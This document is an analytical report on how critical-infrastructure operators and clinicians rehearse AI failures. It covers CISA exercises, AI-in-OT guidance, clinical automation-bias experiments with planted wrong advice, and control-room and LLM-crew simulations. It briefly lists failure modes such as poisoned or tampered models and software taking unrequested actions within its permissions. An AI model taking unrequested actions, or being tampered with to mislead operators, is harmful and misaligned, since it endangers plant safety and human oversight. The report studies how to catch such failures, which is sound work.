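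CISA is also preparing tabletops for CI Fortify, an initiative it launched in May 2026. It wants operators to assume that in a war, attackers will already be inside their networks and outside help will not come. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government* (2026) reports that the agency wants operators to be able to disconnect from outside networks and continue "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". It also wants them to practise replacing systems or changing to manual operation. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, says that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work." On 13 October, acting director Nick Andersen said the tabletop programme was "getting ready to launch" but gave no date, MeriTalk reported.

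Players in these exercises could rehearse an AI outage even if the organisers had not planned one. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A plant that disconnects for a month would lose those features on the first day, along with any model that runs on a supplier's computers. Organisers need only ask players to list the advice that would disappear from their screens. Models on the plant's own equipment would keep running, so players would rehearse only the loss of remote ones.

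### What official guidance asks of operators

CISA and ASD's ACSC published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025 with seven partner agencies from six countries. They advise operators to test AI first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on realistic equipment outside the live plant, and to put it into production only "after sufficient testing in a non-production environment". They also advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because a problem can escalate before anyone notices when AI controls equipment directly.

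Operators are also advised to have failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for "defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when the AI's performance drops too low. Their incident response plans should cover AI failure, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies do not ask operators to rehearse any of this in an exercise or drill. The closest they come is to recommend red teaming, in which specialists try to break the AI, and training staff to check its output against other sensors. The omission is surprising because the same document warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A threshold for returning to manual control is of little use if nobody on shift has run the plant manually for two years. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving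 people fewer chances to step in. If they are right, a fallback that worked in one year's drill could fail a few years later because the people who made it work have left.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on more detailed AI guidance for critical infrastructure. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined it in a two-page concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The guidance is meant to support "rigorous testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and to address "graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation". Their examples of trustworthy AI include optimisation software that alerts human supervisors as conditions worsen, and compliance monitoring with a human in the loop. The note does not mention exercises, and as a plan for guidance it sets no requirements yet. NIST's web page for the wider framework, *AI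 Risk Management Framework*, announces the note but no draft of the guidance. Sheh and Stanley have invited operators to point out gaps in practical advice, so operators can still ask for exercises.

### Which AI failures get rehearsed

The table takes the seven AI failures from the first section and gives the closest inject in the large exercises and kits.

| AI failure | Closest inject | What an AI version would add |
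|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Working without suppliers or the internet (CI Fortify); going manual (CISA's water package) | Finding out which tasks depend on AI |
| Plainly wrong | Valves that move at random (CISA's water package) | A cause that is not an intruder |
| Plausibly wrong | None described | Advice that a competent operator might follow |
| Slow drift | None described | A decline with no clear starting point |
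| False data | A chlorine reading that may be wrong (CISA's water package) | Further advice based on the bad reading |
| Tampering | Intruders in control systems (Liberty Eclipse, Locked Shields, Cyber Coalition) | A model that still gives bad advice after the intruders have gone |
| Unrequested action | A pump that switches itself on and off (CISA's water package) | Software acting within its permissions |

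Organisations rehearse outages and intrusions at scale, and much of that practice would carry over to AI. A control room that can run for a month without its suppliers can also run without a supplier's forecasting model. The smaller AI tabletops cover some of the remaining failures. CISA's included a poisoned email filter, and the French one included an unrequested evacuation. None of these exercises covers plausible errors or slow drift. Both can happen without an attacker, so they fit badly into a scenario about an attack.

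At its next edition in 2027, GridEx could test whether utilities notice a faulty demand forecast, with little extra work. During a simulated heat wave, the control cell could send every participating utility a forecast that is a few per cent too low, among dozens of ordinary messages, and record who questions it and when. Players take part from their own workplaces, so the forecast would reach the people who normally use one, and they could check it against their usual sources. Results from hundreds of utilities would give a detection rate, which no single utility can get from its own tabletop exercise.

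## Clinical simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice

The large sector exercises leave out plausible errors, but medical researchers have been injecting them into simulations for several years. They give clinicians an invented patient and AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice. The patient may be a mannequin with a pulse or a short written case, called a vignette. In most of these experiments, the researchers write the advice themselves and present it as an AI's, so they can control when it is wrong and how badly.

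### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The most realistic of the experiments described here took place at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues sent 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, into a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin they could examine, a working vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers to questions.

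Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They chose before and after seeing the AI's advice, and each time they said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, and the study's main result is based on this answer.

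Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first patient always came with safe advice so that the physicians would begin with some trust in the system. The researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past patient records but had not yet been tested on current patients. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose. In one example, the AI recommended far more noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Altogether there were 228 trials, 76 with unsafe advice.

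Physicians stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of those trials, or about 63 of 76. In about seven others they did not stop it but asked for senior help, and in about six they let it through without asking anyone. The abstract says that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations because it counts the requests for senior help as rejections. Festor and colleagues expected a senior doctor to block the advice, but this is an assumption, since no senior doctor took part in the simulation.

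The 83% figure is better to quote than the 92%, which also counts requests for senior help. Physicians had already asked for senior help in 40% of trials before any AI advice appeared, and the share rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so many of the requests reflected a difficult patient and would have come anyway. The abstract also compares the 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% counts only outright stops, even though physicians asked for help after safe advice too. Counting only outright stops in both cases gives 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice.

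That is still a large gap, but the physicians blocked about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations. Some of those rejections were reasonable disagreement, since there is no agreed correct dose for an individual patient with sepsis. Physicians with identical information had chosen widely different doses even before they saw the AI's advice.

Physicians also changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after seeing unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved from their own first dose towards the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. That fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The physicians whom unsafe advice moved most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring. Even so, an exercise that records only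 whether physicians accepted or rejected the advice would miss a physician who rejects an unsafe dose but still moves their own prescription towards it.

Half of the physicians also provided eye-tracking data. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They did not look at the mannequin, the monitor or the chart any more often, so there was no outward sign that they were investigating why the advice was wrong. They probably recognised the dose as absurd because they had just worked out their own. That comparison is enough to catch an extreme dose, but it would not catch an error that shows up only when someone rereads the blood results.

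In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping or accepting the treatment. (The abstract describes this as changing the dose.) Physicians kept their decision in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior physicians who had stopped an unsafe treatment agreed to let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate for real wards, but they show that a colleague can persuade a physician to reverse a correct rejection, which an experiment with a lone doctor at a screen could not have shown.

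Several features of the design probably inflated the rate at which physicians stopped unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may overstate this rate. The physicians were under no time pressure and had no other deteriorating patient to attend to. Each one examined the patient and committed to a dose before seeing the AI's advice, which a busy doctor may not do. After each patient, the researchers also asked whether the physician would stop the treatment, which was a reminder that it might need stopping.

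### Errors that a competent clinician might accept

Clinicians do much worse when the wrong advice looks ordinary. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

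When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced readers got 45.5% right, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and inexperienced readers 19.8%. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was. A slightly wrong grade is much harder to recognise than an extreme dose, because a competent colleague might have given it.

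Physicians who have studied the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

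Blinded judges gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the sound-advice group and 73.3% in the flawed-advice group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed-advice group received flawed advice on only three of its six cases, so if the whole loss came from those three, scores on them were about 28 points lower. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

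In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 68 participants recruited through a paid online panel. Of these, 59 said they were registered nurses, a group that most of this research leaves out, and nine said they were physicians. The researchers did not check their licences. Each participant judged 21 recommendations on common adult complaints, 11 of them wrong, and learned after each answer whether the AI had been right.

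Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They also failed to accept 112 of 680 correct ones, about one in six, although that count includes people who ran out of time. Before learning each answer, they rated their trust in the recommendation on a seven-point scale. Although they accepted half of the wrong recommendations, on average they rated them about three-quarters of a point lower than the correct ones.

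### How many of these errors would have happened anyway

The nurses' 50% may overstate how often AI misleads people, because a clinician who agrees with a wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake independently. None of these three experiments can separate such mistakes from those the AI caused. The radiologists graded every image with a suggestion in view, and the nurses never gave a diagnosis of their own. In the Pakistani trial, the comparison group had good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

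In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In 140 consultations, a real diagnostic assistant listened to the conversation and displayed its suggestions. In the other 120, it also listened and produced suggestions, but the doctor could not see them.

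The assistant's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it and 47 of those where they could not. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases after adjustment. When it was hidden, they still made the same mistake on their own in 38.8% of cases.

The AI might have caused the 17-point difference, but the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 points in the AI's favour to 37 points against it. Cusacovich and colleagues call the result a possible sign of overreliance and treat it as inconclusive. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is listed among the three authors' affiliations, and the company benefits if this figure is small. The researchers have published their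 data and code, and the doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used the AI. The main weakness is that 98 consultations with a wrong suggestion are too few to settle the matter.

Overall, the same doctors included the right diagnosis among their three guesses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. But doctors working alone had no reference books or internet, which they would normally use in practice.

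Another way to separate the two effects is to record each person's judgement before the advice appears. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did this with 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI rating and could change their answer. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five lesions chosen at random.

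Across 1,115 cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists finished with a wrong or undecided answer in 625 (56%), which looks similar to the nurses' result. In 543 of those 625 cases, though, their first answer had already been wrong or undecided. The advice turned a correct answer into an incorrect one in only 82 cases. Dermatologists who started with the right answer kept it after seeing wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

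The dermatologists were just as reluctant to change their answers when the AI was right. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was correct, and the dermatologist accepted the AI's answer in 139 of them. The other 1,245 errors went uncorrected, about 15 times the number that bad advice caused. Because the dermatologists so rarely changed their answers, the AI raised their accuracy by only one percentage point on average.

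*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice under time pressure. Thirty-five clinicians from surgery, emergency medicine and critical care watched videos of injured children's cases and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice described each case for about a minute and a half, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish while a countdown ran. Each participant received nine correct and three incorrect AI recommendations. The researchers put the errors in borderline cases, where a mistake by the AI would seem natural.

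Almost no participants changed their answers because of the bad advice. The analysis excluded one participant because of technical trouble, leaving 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation. In 31 of them, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, two answers switched to the wrong one after the recommendation appeared, and one switched to the right one. Another six people gave their first answer only after seeing the wrong recommendation and got it wrong, so bad advice accounts for at most eight errors. Good advice had more effect, with 15 switches to the right answer. These results are reassuring about automation bias, but the trauma clinicians were right only a little over half the time without AI, and many had decided before hearing the examination findings.

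### Why the results differ

The table compares the seven experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | How wrong | Time pressure | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care physicians | 2 of 6 | Extreme over- or underdoses | None | Physicians stopped 83%, and 29% of safe advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the 40 test images | A wrong grade of suspicion | None mentioned | 20% to 46% of grades correct, against about 80% with right advice |
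| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians with AI training | 3 of 6 in the flawed group | Planted diagnostic errors | 75 minutes for six cases | Average score of 73.3%, against 84.9% with sound advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | Wrong advice on common complaints | 45 seconds a case for half the group | Participants accepted 50% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | 51 of 140 where visible | The assistant's own errors on hard cases | None mentioned | 55.8% agreed, against 38.8% with the suggestion hidden (inconclusive) |
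| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Lesions wrongly classed as benign or malignant | None mentioned | 14% of correct first answers lost |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 trauma clinicians | 3 of 12 | Wrong answers in borderline cases | Countdown clock | 2 of 102 answers switched to the wrong one |

Averaging the last column would be misleading because it combines different events: stopping a treatment, accepting a recommendation and abandoning one's own correct answer. People abandon a correct answer much less often than they agree with a wrong AI. The simulations also give wrong advice far more often than most working systems do, and a later section explains why that distorts the results.

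Clinicians seem to resist bad advice better when they reach a judgement before the advice arrives. The three groups that resisted it best were the intensive-care physicians and the dermatologists, who always judged first, and the trauma clinicians, most of whom did. The radiologists, nurses and family doctors had advice in front of them while they were still making up their minds. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people commit to an answer first reduced their acceptance of AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. This fits the dermatologists' record of turning down good advice. The groups also differed in specialty, task and the size of the errors, so the order of events may explain less than it appears to.

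How easily a clinician can check the advice probably matters too. In the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) proposes that AI helps most when it points at something, such as a spot on a scan, because a doctor can look at the spot and decide. Checking a finished diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as much thought as working it out from scratch. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. The intensive-care result is consistent with it, since a physician who has a rough dose in mind can spot a tenfold overdose at a glance.

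Evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is limited. In the nurse experiment, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and half had unlimited time. The two groups accepted almost the same number of wrong recommendations, 189 and 185 out of 374. But they judged different cases, and 24 of the hurried group's answers to wrong advice were missing. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two further experiments with non-experts. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants saw the AI's recommendation after making a first decision, and those with more time were more willing to adopt it.

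These experiments suggest that time pressure makes doctors rely more on whatever information came first. If a doctor examines the patient before opening the software, time pressure may protect against bad advice, but if an alert sends the doctor to the bedside, it will make the doctor more vulnerable to that advice. Hospital exercises should therefore present the AI's advice at the same point in the work as the real system does, even when this makes the experiment less controlled.

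Labelling advice as AI-generated may matter less than expected. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

### When the AI misses something

All of these experiments tested errors of commission. Errors of omission get less attention, although hospital AI may more often cause harm by missing a cancer or failing to sound an alert. Sánchez reviews the best evidence, an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the AI got wrong.

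On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The same people read the same images both ways, so the difficulty of the images does not explain the drop. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for shorter periods.

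Physicians in the intensive-care study looked to the screen when the advice was strange, whereas here the missing prompt drew readers' attention away from the cancer. With only ten readers and a test set full of failures, this study is more a warning than a measurement, but a 32-point drop is hard to dismiss. Designers of a hospital exercise with time for only one silent failure might do better to withhold an alert than to inject a bad recommendation.

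### Whether explanations, experience or training help

Developers often add explanations to an AI's output in the hope that a clinician will notice when the reasoning is bad. Festor and colleagues gave their invented AI four kinds:

- A description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.
- The predicted change in the patient's risk of dying in the short term.
- The five pieces of patient data that had counted most.
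- The three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation.

Physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They did not turn to the explanations when something looked wrong, which is how developers intend them to be used. Explanations could still be useful, because the physicians may not have needed one to reject an absurd dose.

Mastrianni and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. They also note that explanations can raise clinicians' confidence in an AI even when the clinicians think the explanations are poor. Sánchez points out that most explanations of this kind are approximations computed after the model has made its prediction. They do not reproduce the model's actual calculation, and two methods can give contradictory accounts of the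 same prediction. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could increase overreliance.

One alternative is a display that gives the clinician facts but no recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues also tested this, with a screen that collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings as the voice reported them. Accuracy was slightly higher than with no AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only the version that added recommendations was clearly more accurate than working without AI, even though a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. A hospital that removes recommendations to avoid automation bias may lose the benefit along with the risk.

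Experience gives doctors only limited protection against wrong AI advice. In the mammography study, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, so they were less likely to follow its bad advice but also less likely to follow its good advice. Those with more than five years in the specialty benefited from the AI about as much as those with fewer. In the intensive-care study, senior and junior physicians stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, 83% and 79%.

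Knowledge of the particular task may matter more than years in the job. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with the help of a fictitious AI. Only 10% correctly disagreed with the AI when it was wrong, and those who knew some dermatology did better. In a test by Küper and colleagues on similar images, specialists kept 86% of their correct answers. The two experiments scored people differently, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is plausible. If task knowledge does matter more, the staff most at risk are those using AI for work outside their specialty, which is a common reason for buying it.

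The Pakistani trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong AI advice. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a great deal or not at all. Measuring its effect would require trained and untrained groups, each split between sound and flawed advice. Feedback is a simpler kind of training, and in the nurse experiment it did not obviously work. Participants accepted 28 of 68 recommendations (41%) on the first wrong case, before they had seen the AI fail. They accepted 51% over the next ten wrong cases, although they learned the right answer every time and lost points for each mistake. The later cases may have been harder, so this is only weak evidence that feedback fails.

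Dratsch has suggested other measures, such as showing how confident the system is in each output and making sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Neither was part of the mammography experiment.

Participants in the nurse experiment trusted the bad recommendations less but still accepted half of them when they could only accept or reject. On a real ward, a nurse who is unsure can ask someone. The junior physicians at Imperial asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for their seniors. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations. Whether the referrals would have prevented harm depends on how quickly a senior colleague answers and whether that colleague examines the patient or just reads the same screen. An exercise could test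 this by having a real senior doctor take the calls with the same wrong advice in front of them.

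## Control-room simulations with energy, water and process operators

Control-room operators see their plant or grid only through screens, whereas a clinician who doubts an AI can examine the patient. Much of what the screens show comes from the same sensors that feed the AI, so to check its advice operators have to find a second reading or call someone on site. Researchers use simulators to study how people handle faults under these conditions, and some have added AI advice to the simulated screens.

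### What an operator simulator reproduces

An operator simulator is built around a computer model of the plant. When a participant opens a valve, the model calculates how pressure, temperature and flow change over the next few minutes and updates the screens. Participants have to deal with the delays and the results of their own mistakes.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. One screen shows the whole plant, another shows a single section with its controls, and a third has graphs, an alarm list and written procedures. Participants can silence or acknowledge an alarm, or click it to open its procedure. The simulator logs every action, so the researchers can time reactions without an observer.

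The AI advice appears in an extra box on the third screen and comes from two models. The first, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, looks for signs of a fault before any alarm sounds. It names the likely cause and shows only the steps of the procedure that apply. The second model, which was trained by trial and error on the simulator, calculates the exact setting for a valve or pump. The box displays that setting only if it falls within the first model's range of reasonable values. This check would block an extreme setting but would not catch a wrong diagnosis, because the same model supplies both the diagnosis and the range.

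Crew roles are the hardest part to reproduce. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koster (2025) observed eight operators in a control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. Regular operators each look after a region and do the routine switching, while a senior operator oversees the whole grid and takes over the difficult overloads. Participants in the formaldehyde simulator work alone, apart from a supervisor they contact during one fault. This leaves out the shift handover and most decisions about when to call someone more experienced.

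### GridOptions, an AI adviser in a working control room

TenneT's operators already have GridOptions, a tool that suggests what to do. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Its developers, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describe it in *GridOptions Tool*.

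The tool deals with congestion. Operators can relieve it by paying a power station to produce less, or by changing how lines connect inside a substation so that the current takes other paths. Changing the connections costs almost nothing by comparison, but it is difficult because there are so many possible combinations, even in the small part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid that the tool covers, which has nine controllable substations.

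GridOptions works on the evening before the day in question, using forecasts of demand and generation:

1. It calculates the flow on every line for each permitted combination at each time step, both in normal operation and after the loss of any one component.
2. It keeps combinations that stay within the limits, and prefers those that do so for many hours.
3. It links them into strategies for the whole day. It does this many times, each time giving a different weight to low loading, simplicity and little switching.
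4. It groups similar strategies and picks 20 to 30 varied ones.
5. It recalculates those with the more exact software that TenneT uses in its operations.

A dashboard then shows the heaviest loading in each hour under each strategy, with hours that exceed warning levels in yellow or red, and the operator chooses a strategy. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

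In practice, the first version offered less than this. The full calculation took too long, and a new set of strategies every day would have overloaded operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the developers review with them about once a month. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), by another group of researchers, points out that the tool covers only a small section of the grid and is too slow for use during the day. Researchers are developing faster methods, including two new algorithms for the same day-ahead problem in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026).

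The version Viebahn and colleagues describe relies on calculation and search, and they list machine learning as a later improvement. Its errors would most likely come from its inputs. They say day-ahead data are usually flawed, for instance because forecasts are uncertain. An error in the grid model would be worse, because the search and the final check both use that model and could both miss the error.

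Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that GridOptions reduces the risk of both too much and too little reliance on AI, because it gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The design is sensible, but it protects operators only against choosing poorly among the options. If the forecast underestimates tomorrow's sunshine, every strategy on the dashboard will be based on that error, and operators won't find it by comparing them.

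### Experiments in which the plant fails and the AI works

Abbas and colleagues tested their AI adviser on 47 students, whom they describe as non-experts. Each participant dealt with three injected plant faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. About half had the AI adviser, while the others had only the on-screen procedures. The AI group reacted and recovered faster, saw fewer alarms and set the controls closer to the values in the procedures, but the final state of the plant was nearly the same in both groups.

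The paper is inconsistent on two results that matter for AI failure. Overall performance was better without the AI according to the results section, but better with the AI according to the discussion. The abstract and conclusion report that the AI improved situational awareness, meaning participants' grasp of what the plant was doing, but the results and discussion report lower awareness in the AI group. If awareness was lower, the AI made participants faster but less able to notice when it went wrong.

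Abbas and colleagues also averaged the three faults into one score per participant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator and faults in *Managing the unexpected* but analysed each fault separately. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One group had a plain alarm list, a second had prioritised alarms, a third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus the AI. The two papers share authors and conditions, and probably many participants, so they are better counted as one experiment.

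Nitrogen keeps the methanol tank under pressure, and if the pressure drops too far, air gets in and can form a flammable mixture. The table compares the fourth group with the third to show what the AI added.

| Injected fault | What the participant had to do | What the AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic control of the tank's pressure fails | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | Faster reaction and recovery and fewer alarms, but no safer outcomes |
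| The main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a backup that starts slowly, and turn down the pump meanwhile | Faster and more accurate responses, fewer alarms and safer outcomes |
| A cooling fault heats the reactor and sets off a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, while a field worker makes the repair | Participants acknowledged more alarms, with no significant change in outcomes |

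The AI helped operators least during the alarm flood, when they would most want help. This may be partly because the recommended setting kept changing as the reactor heated up. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the model needs to allow for the time a person takes to act, since a correct setting can be out of date by the time someone enters it.

Prioritising the alarms, which required no AI advice, seemed to help in the flood, because fewer participants failed outright than with the plain list. But Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests on those two groups, so one or two would look significant by chance, and the p-value for this result was not far below the usual threshold.

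Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students, after training and a qualification test, used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Here too the software worked, and the participants were not licensed operators.

### Experiments in which the AI is wrong

None of these control-room experiments made the AI fail. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggested setting as optimal and use a participant's distance from it as a measure of performance. An operator who correctly ignored a bad suggestion would score poorly on that measure.

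No published experiment appears to have given operators in energy, water, nuclear or process control rooms deliberately wrong advice from an AI adviser, whereas medical researchers have published several such experiments. This excludes anything that utilities do in their own training centres and older research on simpler automation, such as alarms that miss a fault. The gap is still notable because GridOptions is already in use.

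The European project AI4REALNET, which develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, is a likely place for an operator trial with a planted AI error, but it does not appear to have published one. The project's framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, sets out how operators and AI should share decisions and calls for continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour, but it is a design proposal with no experiment. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems and three other engineering fields, and lists inadequate human oversight among the gaps that recur in all four.

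*Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how operators respond to faulty software advice. The researchers showed an operator proposed grid configurations, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into rules for the software. The operator's reasons for rejecting configurations would help exercise designers write plausible but wrong advice, but the study was not designed to measure how often operators on shift accept such advice.

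No published experiment seems to have put water operators in a simulator with AI advice of any kind. The results of the formaldehyde simulations apply only partly to waterworks. A waterworks also has tanks, pumps, valves and alarms, but the simulated faults developed within minutes and set off alarms, whereas a chlorine sensor can drift for weeks without setting one off. An experiment on that failure would have to compress those weeks into a single session.

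The formaldehyde simulator could test wrong advice with little extra work. Its first two faults both trigger the low-pressure alarm on the methanol tank but need different responses. Researchers could cut off the main nitrogen supply and have the AI box display a pressure-control fault instead. A participant who followed the advice would adjust the nitrogen valve by hand while the pressure kept falling. The time the participant took to open the procedures or try the backup would measure automation bias. Eye-tracking suggests that people would differ, since some participants in the AI group looked only at the suggestions while others checked them against the procedures.

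### Crews made of language models

Experienced operators are hard to recruit. Koster had to question TenneT's operators during their shifts because they could not leave their work for interviews. Abbas and colleagues hope eventually to replace participants with a simulated person. They describe an earlier attempt, an operator model that used eye-tracking data and broadly matched the behaviour of 11 people in one task.

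Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulate a whole nuclear control-room crew with three copies of a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In their system, *TEAM-SimHRA*, the copies play a senior supervisor, a coordinator and a junior operator. Each copy is given a written role that describes its knowledge, responsibilities, rank and usual behavior under stress. At the start of each round, the software presents the next event in the accident. The three then speak in order of rank, and each reads everything said before.

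Another copy moderates. After each round, it looks for behaviour that does not fit a character's role or the historical record, and sends that character a hidden note to correct it. A final model reads the transcript and scores the crew on five measures, including how long it took to reach the right diagnosis and how far concerns went unspoken.

Xiao and colleagues checked the system against two accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misread the state of the reactor for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff continued with a dangerous test under pressure from a senior engineer. A run passed if every applicable measure fell within a range taken from the historical record.

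| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 30 | 20 |
| Runs with a readable score | 23 | 19 |
| Runs that passed | 10 (43.5% of those scored) | 10 (52.6% of those scored) |

Every failed run failed on the same measure, the share of the crew's procedural decisions that were wrong, which ranged from 0 to 100% in both accidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rather than the simulated crew, and the other measures were steady, which is consistent with this explanation. But a risk analyst who needs an error rate cannot use one that varies this much.

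The best match was the delay at Three Mile Island, which averaged 134.8 minutes in the runs that passed, though this is less impressive than it looks. In all 23 scored runs the delay was between 130 and 140 minutes, a span of one ten-minute round. The moderator's most frequent correction was to stop the characters from interpreting events better than the real crew had. In pilot runs without a moderator, the characters reached the right diagnosis much earlier than the real crew did. The characters also had the real operators' names, and the language model was very probably trained on accounts of both accidents.

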